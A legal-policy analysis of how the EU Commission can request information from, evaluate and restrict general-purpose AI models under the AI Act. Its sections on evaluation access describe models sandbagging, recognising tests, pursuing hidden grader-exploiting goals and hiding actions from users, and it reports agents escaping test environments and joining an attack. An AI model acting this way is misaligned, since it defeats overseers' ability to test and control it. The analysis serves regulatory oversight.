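The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, and they were officially announced on 1 September. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) linked the requests to the summer's incidents.

Regnier later said that the requests had two strands, one on safety and security and the other on copyright and transparency.

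The safety strand covered how providers of advanced models reduce risks. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know whether providers protected their models and physical infrastructure well enough to stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access providers gave outside evaluators, how they handled outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored the use of their models after release.

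In a speech on 9 October, she told the scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, according to Constantin. She said the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, she described the topics as "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", which closely matched her account in August.

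The questions are well suited to the events of the summer, since a model may escape from a test because the environment was weak, because nobody outside the company had examined the setup, or because nobody was watching closely enough. But the questions are mostly about procedure. Even if a company describes an excellent monitoring system, the AI Office will not know whether that system would catch an agent trying to evade it.

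The copyright requests were simpler. Virkkunen said they went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not replied to informal questions about copyright. The Commission already had evidence of a possible breach, since anyone can check whether a company has published a summary. The formal requests were harder for companies to ignore than the informal questions.

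Reports differ on how many companies received each kind of request. Euractiv reports that more than 30 were asked about copyright and gives no figure for safety. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, attributes the same figure to a Commission spokesman but applies it to both kinds of request together. The companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia. Both accounts would be right if every company received the copyright questions and some also received the safety questions. Mätzler's description supports this, since he says providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

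Mätzler also outlines what the AI Office expected of all providers. By August, they should have worked out whether their models counted as general-purpose and whether they carried systemic risk, drafted their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply with its three chapters. Mätzler's firm acts as a representative for providers, so he saw the process from the recipients' side.

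### Whether OpenAI and Anthropic were in the first round

The Commission has not published a list of recipients, and the accounts of who received what are hard to reconcile.

Virkkunen said some developers had received no request because they were already in close dialogue with the Commission. OpenAI and Anthropic fit that description, as both had been discussing the incidents with the Commission since at least July. Neither immediately replied to Euractiv. In September the Commission still would not say whether the two companies had received a formal request. Cornelißen, citing Agence Europe, writes that the letters had gone mainly to companies with no informal contact with the AI Office.

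In October, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny, relaying the article, writes that the AI Office had sent both companies requests. Euronews published the article on the day of Virkkunen's speech in Dublin, which described requests in general terms and named no company. A reader could therefore easily take the speech to mean that the two companies had been among the first recipients.

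A December report makes a different sequence more likely. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg article that dates the requests to the two companies to October. Bloomberg's sources said that the Commission had asked for more detail about the breaches and asked whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU. Those questions concern particular events, while the August letters dealt with a provider's general practices.

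The evidence suggests a broad round in August that probably left out OpenAI and Anthropic, followed by specific requests to both in October. Both companies could still have received letters each time, because Virkkunen's remark on 9 October about "the most advanced models around the world" could include their models.

If this sequence is right, the Commission dealt informally with the two companies with the best-known incidents for about two months after its powers took effect. Supporters of dialogue can argue that the AI Office was learning enough from the talks to hold back, and that it changed course when the documents fell short. Critics such as Benifei can answer that the companies with the most serious incidents were among the last to face a formal demand. The critics have the stronger argument here, because the documents did not satisfy the Office.

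### What signing the Code changes

Every provider has to answer a request under Article 91, whether or not it has signed the Code of Practice. Signing mainly affects what the AI Office already knows, and therefore what it needs to ask.

Signatories to the Code have agreed to produce a common set of documents. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for information about a model. Under the safety and security chapter, the provider of a model with systemic risk writes a framework explaining how it will assess and reduce risks, and gives the AI Office a report on the model at release. The Office can compare the report with the framework and ask the provider to explain any departures.

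A provider that does not adhere to the Code must explain its own approach. The Commission's guidelines suggest a gap analysis, which compares the provider's measures with those in the Code. The guidelines also warn of extra requests for information, which may continue throughout a model's life and cover changes the provider makes after release.

In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter of the Code, so it has to show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

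Extra questions are not a legal penalty. Each request must still meet the tests in Article 91, and refusing to sign a voluntary code does not breach the Act. But lawyers and engineers have to spend time on every answer, so compliance may cost a non-signatory more. Christoph sees this as a useful incentive to sign. A provider could object that a code stops being voluntary if the regulator burdens those who decline to sign it. The Commission would reply that it has to ask a non-signatory for what signatories have already told it, which is persuasive as long as the questions seek the same information.

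The first round of requests seems to have depended more on developers' contact with the Commission than on whether they had signed the Code, since Virkkunen did not mention the Code when she explained why some developers had received no request. Signing may spare a company routine questions, but OpenAI and Anthropic had signed and both later received formal requests about the incidents.

### What the answers can establish

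Requests work best where the law requires a document. If a provider has no technical documentation, copyright policy or summary of its training data, a request will reveal this, and the Commission can establish the breach without testing the model. Much of Article 53 consists of such documentation duties. Providers of models without systemic risk have no substantive duties beyond that article, so careful questions may be enough to enforce most of the rules that apply to them.

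The duties for models with systemic risk are harder to check from documents. Outside experts can judge whether the methods in a provider's test report were sound, but the report does not prove that the model would behave the same way under different tests. Likewise, a written security policy may restrict access to the model's weights, but a skilled attacker may still find a way to copy them. If the AI Office knows what to ask for, such as logs, earlier drafts and the names of outside evaluators, it can check for inconsistencies, which makes it riskier for a provider to give a false account.

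Formal requests for information are also useful when the answers are poor, because a vague reply strengthens the Commission's case for demanding access to the model. A provider that wants to avoid inspection therefore has a reason to answer fully. BSA prefers documents to inspections, but that approach works only if companies do answer fully.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both replied to the October requests. In early December a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, as Stanciuc reports. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, and that these could open in December or be delayed until January.

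## How deeply the Commission may inspect a model

If the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic do not satisfy the Commission, it can test their models itself. Article 92 allows it to demand access to a general-purpose AI model and evaluate it with its own staff or outside experts. The dispute is over how deep that access should go. Testers who only exchange messages with a model may miss some of its abilities, but deeper access exposes a company's secrets and may make the model's weights easier to steal.

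### Grounds for an evaluation

The European Commission's *Article 92* gives two grounds for an evaluation. The first is to assess whether a provider complies with the Act, "where the information gathered pursuant to Article 91 is insufficient". This ground covers any general-purpose model, but the AI Office must first have made a formal request and found the answer insufficient. Documents that a provider volunteers do not seem to count, since the Office did not gather them under Article 91. This may help explain why the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests after months of talks.

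The second ground is to investigate systemic risks at EU level. It covers only models with systemic risk, and the AI Office does not need to request information first. Under the article, a qualified alert from the scientific panel is a typical reason for such an investigation, but the Office can also start one on its own initiative.

The AI Office must consult the AI Board before evaluating a model on either ground, but the Board has no veto. The Act sets no deadline or form for the consultation, so the Office could probably complete it in writing within days if a risk were urgent.

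The Commission's request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and mention the fines for refusing. Under Article 2 of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, the request takes the form of a decision, which also specifies the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access. An EU decision binds the company it addresses, so the provider cannot treat the request as optional.

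PPC Land (2026) reported that AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected to the draft of these rules because it gave providers no way to contest the terms of access before having to comply. The final rules still have no such procedure. A provider can ask for more time if it gives its reasons before the deadline, and the Commission will consider whether a delay would harm the investigation.

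### What each kind of access reveals

The Act mentions access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission gives a longer list of examples in Article 2 of the Implementing Regulation.

With API access, testers send the model prompts and read its replies, much as a customer's software does. They can measure its knowledge, try to provoke forbidden behaviour, and set it long tasks that involve operating other software. Most people who misuse a model also reach it this way, so the results are a good guide to the risks of ordinary use. But replies may have passed through the provider's filters, so testers may be unable to tell whether the model lacks an ability or a filter is hiding it. The access decision can set minimum standards for speed and capacity, which matter when a test involves thousands of long tasks.

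Source code is the software that trains the model, runs it and applies its safeguards. Testers can use it to see which replies a filter blocks or what behaviour the training rewarded. BSA saw no added value in access to source code and asked the Commission to remove it from the list, fearing that proprietary information could reach competitors. Removing it would have changed little, because the Act itself names source code.

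With access to the weights, testers can run the model without the filters around it. They can also fine-tune it, or train it a little further, for example on worked solutions to a task it seems unable to do. If it does the task well after only a few examples, it probably had the ability already. Testers can also study the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

Access to the hosting infrastructure lets testers see how well the provider secures the model and monitors what it does. They could check whether a test environment is really cut off from the internet, which makes this access especially relevant to the summer's incidents. BSA pointed out that many providers rent their computers from cloud companies and thousands of independent users may be running an open model. It asked the Commission to limit this access to infrastructure the provider owns or controls.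 The final text has no such limit, but Article 92 places the duty to give access on the provider, which cannot open another company's data centre.

The Commission may also ask to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". The Implementing Regulation does not define system state, which could plausibly include the hidden instructions and stored information in a session, as well as the model's activations. BSA objected that an evaluation should not be an intervention and that the wording might let testers alter a model in live use. The Commission kept the word "modify", but "during interaction" suggests changes within a test session. Such changes help testers find the causes of a model's behaviour, because they can alter one thing inside the model and see whether its behaviour changes.

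The list also includes "internal access", another undefined term. It may mean access to the provider's own tools and versions of the model that customers never see.

The Commission's access may include "all levels of access granted to employees", but is not limited to those levels. AI & Partners had criticised the draft's reference to employees as "an inconsistent, provider-dependent standard". The final wording partly addresses this criticism, because a provider cannot narrow an inspection by restricting its employees' access, but it makes it less clear how far the Commission's access can extend.

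The main limit on the Commission's access is that it must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". BSA said the draft did not tie access to those objectives, and it wanted the stricter words "necessary and proportionate". Article 78 of the Act already restricts the Commission to data it strictly needs, so the difference in wording may matter less than it seems.

The provider must make sure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes the evaluation. Usage caps that cut a test short would probably break this rule, as would an automatic ban on any account used to ask about weapons. Requiring testers to use a secure terminal probably would not, provided they could still do their work there.

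### What tests through an API can miss

If testers get a model to do something dangerous through an API, they have shown that it can, and they don't need deeper access to do so. If they find nothing dangerous, the result is harder to interpret. The model may be safe, the testers may have asked the wrong questions, or the model may have deliberately underperformed, which evaluators call "sandbagging".

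Uuk cites an April 2025 test of OpenAI's o3 model by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. METR warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" and that it had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results. Uuk concludes that METR could not have detected deliberate underperformance without seeing the model's internal reasoning. He also cites a January 2026 study by Charnock and colleagues, who found that outside evaluators typically work through an API and cannot examine a model's activations or weights.

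METR's problem supports Uuk's case for more access than an ordinary customer has, but it does not show that evaluators always need the weights. A provider can show testers the model's written reasoning while keeping the weights on its own servers.

An experiment at Anthropic compared deeper access with API access more directly. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue the hidden aim of winning high scores by exploiting errors in the automated graders used in training (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*). Four teams that did not know the aim then investigated the model. The three teams with the weights and training data discovered the aim, but the fourth, which had only API access, did not.

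The experiment was small, and the fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the weights may not explain why the other teams succeeded. The training data may have mattered just as much. The Implementing Regulation does not list training data among its examples of access, but the list is not exhaustive, and the Commission could also request the data under Article 91.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor et al., 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, tested several ways of detecting deliberate underperformance. One team prepared five models, training some of them to underperform under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Tests based only on the models' answers failed because the underperforming models imitated weaker ones convincingly. Further training worked better, since even one correct example was enough to restore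 the hidden ability. But it sometimes improved the other models too, so a jump in score did not prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately.

This supports letting the Commission fine-tune a model. The provider would not have to hand over the weights, because it could offer fine-tuning through a controlled interface, as some providers already do for customers.

Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked models which came from tests and which from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with a human baseline of 0.92.

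*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) showed that models take fewer covert actions, such as hiding from users what they have done, when they are aware that they might be in a test. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3 to avoid covert actions, and the rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 kinds of test. But models often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement.

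The problem has since become more acute. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended. The figure does not show that the model was sure it was being tested, or that it behaved better as a result. But testers will find it hard to determine whether suspicion changes the model's behaviour, because only about four runs in every hundred are free of suspicion and available for comparison.

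Deeper access offers a way around a model's ability to recognise tests. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic reported finding activations linked to the model's suspicion of being tested. When its researchers suppressed them, misaligned behaviour increased in some tests. An outside tester could not repeat this experiment through an ordinary API, so the Commission had good reason to keep the word "modify".

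The evidence supports CCIA Europe's view that the Commission should normally start with an API, but it does not support stopping there. Deeper access is most useful when an API test finds nothing and the AI Office still has good reason to worry. The Office could avoid losing weeks on a second request by setting out further levels of access in the first decision.

Uuk also asked for access to the model before and after the provider adds safeguards. Testing the first version shows what the model could do if someone removed or evaded the safeguards, and testing the second shows how much risk remains with them in place. The final rules do not mention the two versions, though the Commission could probably demand both where the evaluation needs them. The rules also do not set a length for evaluations. Uuk had asked for extendable periods that match the model's complexity and risk.

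Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that access is necessary but that providers still partly decide what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. The Commission's testers will also have to decide how much evidence is enough.

### What deeper access costs providers

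The Commission published its draft rules on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* summarises the draft, and PPC Land quotes it at length. The main changes to the rules on evaluations were these:

| Subject | Draft, March 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of access | No explicit link to the purpose of the test | Must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives |
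| Employee-level access | One item on the list | An example that does not limit the Commission |
| How the provider gives access | In a timely and effective manner | Within the deadline and without constraints that materially impede the test |
| Logs of the Commission's access | Provider may have to disable and remove them | Provider may have to disable them |
| Real-time data from a model | Commission decides how to receive it | Commission may first invite the provider's suggestions |
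| Expert's contracts with providers | Past 12 months | At least the past 12 months |
| Expert's declaration of interests | Not required | Required |
| Provider's objections to an expert | No procedure | Provider may submit reasoned observations |

The Commission kept every kind of access that BSA had asked it to delete. BSA objected most strongly to access to the weights. It cited a 2024 study by RAND, an American research organisation, that identified 38 ways to attack the systems that hold them. It also pointed out that the Code of Practice does not require providers to give outside evaluators the weights, and lets them offer API access, tests on the provider's premises or secure hardware instead. This comparison is limited because those evaluators work under a voluntary code, while the Commission is a public authority checking compliance with the law.

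The objection is much stronger against copying the weights than against using them. If the Commission took a copy to Brussels, thieves would have a second target, and the AI Office would have to protect the copy against the same attackers as the provider does. If testers worked with the weights on the provider's servers, they could still fine-tune the model and study its activations. The Implementing Regulation allows "access to model weights" but does not specify where the weights must be. BSA itself suggested secure environments in which the developer keeps custody, and this seems the sensible default.

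If the weights stay at the company, however, the provider controls the computers and could watch the tests. Uuk worries that a company could adapt its model to the tests it observes, so he supported the Commission's power to make providers stop logging its access.

CCIA Europe replied that the power conflicts with providers' duty under the Act to keep models with systemic risk secure. A company without logs may not notice that an intruder has used the testers' account. BSA added that the provider could no longer check whether testers had used their access only for the stated purpose. It proposed that both sides agree on a logging method.

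Both sides raise valid concerns, but about different records. A provider needs to know who connected to its servers and how much data left them to prevent theft, whereas it would need the prompts and the model's replies to adapt a model to a test. The Commission may order a provider to disable logs only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require, so it could stop the logging of prompts and replies and leave the security logs on. BSA's idea of an agreed method would also work if the provider could not read the prompts and replies until the test was over.

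The change from "disable and remove" to "disable" may also help, because a provider could pause a logging system for the test without having to dismantle it.

### The outside experts

The Commission can appoint experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. They must have expertise in AI, be independent of AI providers, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively.

Under Article 3 of the Implementing Regulation, the Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It must also consider the expert's earlier evaluations for the Commission, and any contracts with the provider under evaluation or another provider over at least the previous 12 months. None of these factors automatically excludes the expert. The expert must declare any interests and remain independent throughout the appointment.

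Uuk thought the draft's criteria were too weak. The European Medicines Agency bars its experts from having worked for a drug company in the previous three years, and the European Food Safety Authority asks for declarations covering five years. He wanted the rules to cover research funding, free computing time and seats on advisory boards, which can make experts dependent on a company that doesn't employ them.

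He also recognised that many people who can test advanced models work for the companies that build them, so he suggested letting experts come straight from industry until August 2028 if they had no current ties to providers. After that, a conflict of interest with any provider in the previous 12 months would exclude an expert. He also proposed barring experts from joining a provider for 12 months after an evaluation, so that they would not write a favourable report in the hope of a job.

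The Commission added the declaration of interests but not the ban on later employment. The Implementing Regulation would therefore allow an expert to finish evaluating a model in March and join its provider in April, though the expert would still have to keep what they learned confidential.

The confidentiality rules are stricter than those on independence. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether the expert has, or can use, proper security procedures. Experts must also follow EU law on professional secrecy and the Act's rules on protecting sensitive data and deleting it once it is no longer needed. CCIA Europe had asked for a duty to delete data.

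Providers can submit "reasoned observations" if they believe an expert fails the criteria. The Commission may dismiss an expert if new circumstances cast serious doubt on the expert's independence or if the expert fails to protect confidential information. It may also dismiss an expert based on a provider's observations, but only if they "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria. Even if a provider meets this very high standard, the Commission does not have to act. The paragraph on dismissal mistakenly refers to observations under paragraph 4, although the right to make them is in paragraph 5.

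The Commission normally selects experts by publishing a call for expressions of interest. It can use the responses to build a standing list and later pick experts from it without a new procedure. It can also select experts under the EU's procurement rules or directly appoint members of the scientific panel.

Article 92 expressly allows the Commission to choose experts from the scientific panel to evaluate models. CCIA Europe opposed direct appointment from the panel, arguing that the Act does not give the panel this task and that its members could have conflicts of interest. The second argument is more persuasive, because members who voted for an alert might be reluctant to find it mistaken. The Commission could avoid this by choosing people who had not worked on the alert.

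### From alert to report: a hypothetical case

No one has yet seen the whole procedure in use, so a hypothetical case may help. Suppose an AI company sells a coding model with systemic risk in the EU. The company states in its safety report that the model cannot carry out complex cyberattacks, but academics on the scientific panel notice that it easily solves closely related problems. A majority of the panel sends the AI Office a qualified alert.

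Within two weeks, the Office decides to investigate. It can rely on the second ground in Article 92, so it does not have to request information first. It consults the AI Board and spends a week in structured dialogue with the company to find out which tests the company has run.

The Commission then adopts a decision giving the company three weeks to provide an API with enough capacity for the tests, a version of the model without safeguards, and a way to fine-tune that version on the company's servers. The company must stop recording the content of the tests but can keep its security logs.

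The Commission picks two experts from its standing list. One did paid work for a rival of the provider eight months earlier. The contract falls within the 12-month period, so the Commission has to consider it, and the provider objects to the appointment in its observations. The Commission could keep the expert, but chooses someone else to avoid a later dispute.

The experts give the model 100 hacking tasks in a closed environment. Through the API it solves 15, close to the number in the company's report. After the experts fine-tune it on a few worked examples, it solves 62. They give the same training to a similar model that nobody suspects of holding back, and that model's score rises from 15 to 24. The extra training therefore probably accounts for about 9 of the 47 additional tasks, and most of the rest point to an ability that the ordinary test missed. When the experts restore the safeguards,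 they get the model to complete only three tasks.

The company can fairly say that its safeguards work, and the AI Office that the company underestimated what the model could do if someone got past them or stole the weights. The report should include both results, the methods, and the remaining doubts, such as whether the comparison model was similar enough.

The Implementing Regulation has no rules on the experts' report. The Commission needs a written record if it wants to order changes or impose a fine, but it does not have to publish one or discuss a draft with the provider. If it later issues preliminary findings that rely on the experts' report, the provider can see at least a redacted version. The published summaries that Uuk proposed might let outside researchers check the methods.

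In this example, getting from alert to report might take about four months if testing lasts six weeks. The company could have released a newer model by then, and the AI Office would have to decide whether the results still applied to the newer model or to start again.

### No evaluation yet, and ENISA's separate tests

The Commission had not publicly begun any evaluation under Article 92 by early December 2026. Stanciuc reports that a Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information, which suggests that it had not demanded access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Opening a formal investigation of the companies would not itself start an evaluation, and the Commission can test a model before or after opening an investigation.

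Anthropic and OpenAI gave ENISA access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which the agency tested in September. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said Anthropic did so after "constructive engagement", according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). OpenAI had given access earlier. Regnier did not cite Article 92 or mention a decision ordering either company to cooperate.

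Anthropic had released Mythos 5, a model that can find and exploit weaknesses in software, only to approved partners. Abdullahi (2026), in *EU Gets Access to Anthropic Cyber AI*, notes that European officials could now examine it independently rather than rely only on Anthropic's assessments. The reports do not say whether ENISA had more than API access or whether Anthropic could watch the tests.

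The arrangement also depended on when Anthropic granted access. Anthropic had promised access three months earlier, and the agency still had no access to the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, was able to test a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release.

If ENISA's tests revealed a serious danger, the AI Office could use the findings to justify an investigation of systemic risk and ask for deeper access. An Article 92 decision would then let the Office set a legal deadline, have a say over the technical conditions, and threaten a fine if the company refused, none of which ENISA could do in its negotiations with Anthropic.

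## When the Commission may order changes or take a model off the market

If an evaluation shows that a model is dangerous, or a provider's answers show that the provider is breaking the rules, the Commission can use Article 93 to require changes, from writing a missing document to removing the model from the EU market. The article's conditions can be read strictly or loosely, so it is unclear how much the Commission must prove first. The strongest measures can also be hard to carry out, because a provider can switch off a model on its own servers but cannot retrieve copies that thousands of people have downloaded.

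### How binding a request is

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the Commission's online copy of the current text, it may "request" providers to do three things "where necessary and appropriate":

- take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about one at EU level
- restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it

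Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that does not comply with a request under Article 93, as it does for requests under Article 91. The Future of Life Institute points out that Article 93, unlike Articles 91 and 92, does not expressly oblige the provider to comply. It suggests deriving that obligation from the general duty to cooperate in Article 53(3). The question is mostly theoretical, because the Commission can fine the provider either way.

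The Commission cannot itself switch off a model, however. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that coercive measures on national territory still involve national authorities. If a provider refused to withdraw a model, the Commission would first have to rely on fines.

Scholars have only begun to analyse these powers. The first academic commentary devoted to the Act's rules on general-purpose models started with Chapter V, whereas Article 93 is in Chapter IX. Winter, its general editor, says in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most important provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation", which is certainly true of Article 93.

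### Orders to comply

The first kind of measure covers Articles 53 (documentation, copyright and cooperation) and 54 (EU representatives), but not Article 55, which adds duties for models with systemic risk.

On a strict reading, the Commission therefore cannot simply order a provider to comply with Article 55. Lawmakers named that article in Article 91, which lists the documents the Commission may demand, so they could have named it here too. Leaving it out also makes some sense. A missing document is easy to spot, but judging whether a provider's safeguards are good enough usually takes a test, and the second kind of measure requires one.

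Some Article 55 duties need no test, though. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident, and on the strict reading the Commission could not use Article 93 to order it to file the missing report. A report is not a way of reducing a risk either, so the Commission would have to request the same information under Article 91 or fine the company for the breach.

The Future of Life Institute describes the power more loosely, as one to make providers comply with "their obligations", but it does not argue for including Article 55. The best argument for including it is probably that Article 53 contains the duty to cooperate, and a provider that hides an incident is failing to cooperate. But if that duty covered every other obligation in the Act, lawmakers would have had no reason to mention Article 54 separately. The strict reading, which excludes Article 55, is more convincing. It limits the Commission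 less than it might seem, because the Commission can still fine a provider directly for breaching Article 55.

### Orders to reduce a risk

The Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation of the model under Article 92 has given it a serious and substantiated concern. This standard is higher than the scientific panel's "reason to suspect", but lower than proof that harm has happened or will happen. The Commission does not have to show that the provider broke any rule. A provider that followed every accepted testing method may still have to add safeguards if the Commission's experts find a risk that its own staff missed.

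It is less clear how much of the concern must come from the evaluation itself. The Hugging Face hack is unusually well documented. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) cites a technical report by OpenAI and an independent investigation by researchers at METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Neither this work nor ENISA's tests are an evaluation under Article 92, so on a strict reading the Commission would have to produce the worrying evidence again through its own tests before it could order OpenAI to act on it.

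A looser reading would let the Commission's experts start from the published evidence, examine the logs and check whether the model still behaves the same way. The Act sets no minimum length for an evaluation, and it allows but does not require the Commission to request access to the model. This reading seems reasonable as long as the experts add their own findings. If the Commission merely reissued a company's report as its own, a provider could fairly object that no evaluation had taken place.

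The findings might limit the order, as with the hypothetical coding model from the previous section. That model solved 62 of 100 hacking tasks after some extra training, but only three with its safeguards in place. Those results would support an order to protect the weights better or to screen customers who want to fine-tune the model, but would not easily support taking it away from ordinary users.

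Article 93 does not list the measures the Commission can require. For signatories of the Code of Practice, the Commission could start with measures they have already promised to take. Soares notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to introducing new safeguards when risks are no longer acceptable. A company would struggle to argue that a step it had promised to take was inappropriate.

### Orders to restrict, withdraw or recall a model

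Read literally, Article 93 requires the Commission to evaluate a model before it asks for a new safeguard, but sets no specific condition for the strongest measures, such as a recall.

One way to avoid this odd result is to treat removal from the market as the last of three steps, available only after the other measures have failed. But the text does not set out this sequence, and it would be a poor rule for emergencies. If people were using a model on sale to attack hospitals, the Commission could not reasonably be expected to spend four months testing it and then wait to see whether a new filter worked.

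Christoph describes all three kinds of measure as responses to "noncompliance or serious systemic risk", and market measures as the most extreme. This fits the text well, because a measure has to be necessary for some purpose, and Article 93 mentions only compliance and the reduction of systemic risk. The Commission would therefore have to identify a breach or a systemic risk and explain why a milder measure would not be enough.

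The amount of evidence the Commission needs should also depend on what it asks for. Restricting a model could mean as little as switching off one function for a month, while a recall could end the product. EU law requires the Commission's decisions to be proportionate, so a court would probably expect much stronger evidence for a recall. A provider that published no copyright policy could in theory have its model taken off the market, but only if it had ignored orders and fines for some time.

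| Measure | Strict reading | Loose reading | More convincing reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with the rules | Articles 53 and 54 only | Any duty of the provider | Strict: the text names only two articles |
| Reduce a systemic risk | Concern must come entirely from the Commission's own tests | Evaluation may build on incidents and outside research | Loose, if the evaluation adds its own findings |
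| Restrict, withdraw or recall | Only after the other measures have failed | Whenever the Commission thinks it necessary | In between: a breach or systemic risk, and no milder measure that would work |

### Binding commitments

Under Article 93(3), the provider of a model with systemic risk may be able to avoid an order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission may make these commitments binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

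The commitments must be steps to reduce a systemic risk at EU level. A provider cannot use them to settle a dispute over copyright or missing documents, and the provider of a model without systemic risk cannot use them. A provider can make promises at any time, but the Commission can make them binding only if they are offered in a dialogue that the AI Office has opened.

The procedure greatly benefits both sides because Article 93(3) does not require an evaluation. Suppose an agent escapes from a test and its provider offers to run the riskiest tests without an internet connection and let an outside inspector check the setup every three months. The Commission could make this offer binding within weeks, but it could not order the same steps as risk reduction until it had evaluated the model. The provider would avoid an evaluation and could choose measures that suited its engineers.

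Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where a company can end an investigation by promising to change its behaviour, without the Commission finding that it broke the law. The two procedures differ in some details. In a competition case, the Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover for breaking a binding commitment. It must also publish the main content of proposed commitments and give competitors and customers at least a month to comment. The AI Act requires no such consultation, so businesses that use a model might learn about a deal only after the Commission has accepted it.

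It is also unclear whether the Commission could fine a company for breaking a commitment. Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring a measure that the Commission "requested", and the company could argue that it had offered the commitment without a request. The Commission could reply that its decision had turned the offer into a requirement, or fine the company for the original breach if it could prove one. The Commission would be wise to settle this point in the wording of its first decision.

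Under Article 6 of the Implementing Regulation, the Commission can also reopen a case if a provider breaks its commitments, if the requested measures do not work, if the Commission closed the case based on false or incomplete information, or if the systemic risks change significantly. The last reason could become important because users sometimes discover how to get around a model's safeguards months after its release.

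PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) reported that the draft allowed reopening "at any time". CCIA Europe complained that the draft would leave companies in "a permanent state of legal uncertainty" and asked the Commission to limit reopening to cases with significant new evidence. The Commission removed "at any time", but this may have little effect because the final list of reasons for reopening is still open-ended.

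These rules apply to proceedings that may end in a fine. If the Commission accepts commitments before it opens such proceedings, it has none to reopen and would have to start a new case. The company might then argue that the Commission had already declared that there were no further grounds for action, but this argument would be weak if the company had broken the commitments on which that declaration was based.

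### Interim measures

A model may do harm while the Commission investigates it. Article 5(3) of the Implementing Regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures, including a ban on supplying the model in the EU, before it opens fining proceedings. The Commission must make a "prima facie finding" of infringement, meaning that a first look at the evidence points to a breach. The matter must also be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers.

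The Commission can order interim measures only if there is an infringement, but a breach of any part of the Act is enough, including Article 55. If a model turns out to be dangerous even though its provider followed the rules, the Commission has to use Article 93 instead. The provision on interim measures sets no time limit on them and does not give the provider a right to be heard first.

The AI Act's section on the Commission's powers over model providers does not mention interim measures, which gives some force to CCIA Europe's objection that an implementing regulation cannot go beyond the law it implements. The Implementing Regulation cites as its specific legal basis the paragraphs of the Act that let the Commission make rules on evaluations and on fining proceedings. Interim measures fit poorly under either, since they are not part of an evaluation and the Commission can order them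 only before fining proceedings open. The preamble explains most of the other provisions but not the one on interim measures.

CCIA Europe also argued that the Act and the EU's general law on product checks grant such powers only over AI systems. That overstates the limit, because Article 93 expressly allows the Commission to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It is uncertain whether the Commission can do so on a first look at the evidence.

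Uuk supported the provision, which in his view clarifies that the Commission may act quickly against serious risks, in line with the precautionary principle, under which EU authorities can act before the science is certain. The Commission could also draw on *Camera Care* (1980), a competition case in which the Court of Justice held that it could order interim measures against companies even though the competition regulation of the time did not mention such measures. The Court reasoned that the power to end an infringement would be ineffective if companies could make the final decision pointless in the meantime. The Commission could make the same argument about Article 93.

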